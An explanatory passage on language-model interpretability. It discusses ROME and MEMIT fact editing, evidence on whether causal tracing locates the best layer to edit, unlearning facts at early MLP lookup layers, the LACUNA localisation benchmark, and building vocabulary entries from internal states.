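$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k},$$

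where $C$ records how such input vectors vary over a large collection of text. The new matrix turns $k$ into exactly $v$, and $C$ helps to limit the effect on other inputs. MEMIT, its successor, spreads the change over several layers.

Both methods benefit from locality because an edit works in a new text only if the end of the name still produces a vector close to $k$. But locality may make namesakes hard to separate. If the states at "Jordan" are the same for both men at the edited layer, an edit meant for the player will also change the facts the model retrieves about the statistician.

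Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing finds the best layer to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and edited each fact at several depths. ROME normally edits layer 6, but tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in this score, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total by 0.1 percentage points.

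This comparison had little variation for tracing to explain, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average in every layer tested except the last. Much of the effect of layer choice may therefore come from the last layer, where editing fails. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

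Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing finds where a state carries a fact, but not where new information can replace it. They don't conclude that tracing was useless, because ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, the position tracing identified, than at other tokens. The layer it identified was a worse guide to where to edit.

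A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a model performs a computation. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, heads chosen by a probe worked much better than random heads. When the researchers optimised the edit, random heads did about as well, and both did nearly as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the heads. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were also as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Truthfulness is a broader behaviour than recalling a fact, but the result shows why an edit should be compared with edits at random locations.

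### Unlearning at the lookup stage

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) argues that the problem is how researchers choose the location. Causal tracing measures effects on the model's output, so it can favour components that extract a fact over those that look it up. If an edit only blocks the extraction, the model may still retrieve the fact when the question is worded differently.

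They used the athlete task to search for the lookup stage in three newer models. A probe for the athlete's sport improved sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Those ranges end between a fifth and three-tenths of the way through the models. They then trained models to forget which athletes play basketball, updating only the MLPs in those layers, and compared the results with those from training other parts.

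| Parts trained | Recall in the original format | Recall in multiple-choice questions | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The advantage is large over causal tracing but much smaller over training the whole model. With four possible answers, a model that had lost the fact and chose evenly among them would score about 25 per cent. A score of 11 per cent suggests that the model is suppressing "basketball" rather than choosing without any information.

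In another test, the researchers edited the models to associate selected athletes with the wrong sports, then retrained them on the true sports of half of these athletes. The models' accuracy on the other half recovered to as much as 63 per cent after edits guided by causal tracing, but only to about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup MLPs. Here too, training the whole model or randomly chosen parts was competitive. Guo and colleagues also found that attention beyond layer 2 affected the sport signal in these models, unlike in Pythia, but they left attention out of the lookup stage because earlier studies had attributed lookup mainly to MLPs.

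The results of Guo and colleagues don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts the best layer for changing it. Guo's team instead chose layers for a whole set of facts and tested whether the change lasted.

Neither group could check its locations against a known answer. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created a known answer by training models on invented people's personal details and letting those details update only selected weights. They then tested whether unlearning methods change the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method scored 0.515. One of the methods tested, AlphaEdit, builds on ROME and MEMIT.

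A method given the location of the right weights scored 0.915, as expected, since it could change only those weights. More usefully, it made the model forget the addresses while keeping other knowledge, and fewer addresses resurfaced after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, the best existing method prevented resurfacing equally well. The test also scatters the details at random over nearly all layers, so it can't show whether early MLPs are the right target for facts a model has learned normally.

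Other recent work separates finding a fact from removing it. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) adds weight-transplant tests to causal tracing and reports that the MLP layers it identifies are important for making models of text and images forget particular people. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) points out that training changes a model, so different parts may matter afterwards.

A model can also forget a topic with less damage to its other knowledge when the two are better separated. Wybitul and colleagues trained six small models with different degrees of separation between biology and other topics, then made each forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the least separated model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the best-separated ones under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times as much under a third. They did not compare layers, but early MLPs could be a difficult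 target for unlearning because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated phrases.

The main evidence for editing the lookup stage therefore comes from experiments by Guo and colleagues. Targeting a precise location can help when that location is known, but researchers don't yet have a reliable way to find it in an ordinary model.

### Adding words to a vocabulary

Some applications only need to read early states, so this dispute doesn't affect them. One is adding entries to a model's vocabulary, which lets it process a language in fewer tokens. Developers usually add the most frequent sequences, but Mehta and colleagues add those that the model already assembles internally.

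Kaplan and colleagues' test of whether a model can repeat a word split into several tokens from a single state can be used to expand the model's vocabulary. Each word that passes becomes a vocabulary entry. Its first embedding comes from the state at the word's last token, in the earliest layer where the test succeeds. A linear map, fitted on words already in the vocabulary, converts this state into an embedding. FragMend, an extension by Mehta and colleagues, also accepts parts of words, such as "Lay" in "Layla".

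In tests on Qwen3-30B, choosing entries this way gave a better balance between accuracy and token count than choosing by frequency. With only 1,000 training texts, FragMend produced two to three times as many entries as the whole-word method. A fragment can occur in many words, so it has several possible embeddings. Using the embedding from the word where the fragment appeared in the earliest layer, instead of averaging them all, raised reading-comprehension accuracy in Gujarati from 50.1 to 55.0 per cent. After two further refinements, the gain in Gujarati shrank to 1.9 points, and averaging did slightly better in Burmese.

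The method works best for languages written in non-Latin scripts that the model already supports. For languages written in the Latin script, averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces gave better starting values. Accuracy fell in languages the model does not officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic, probably because the model had not learned to assemble their words well enough.
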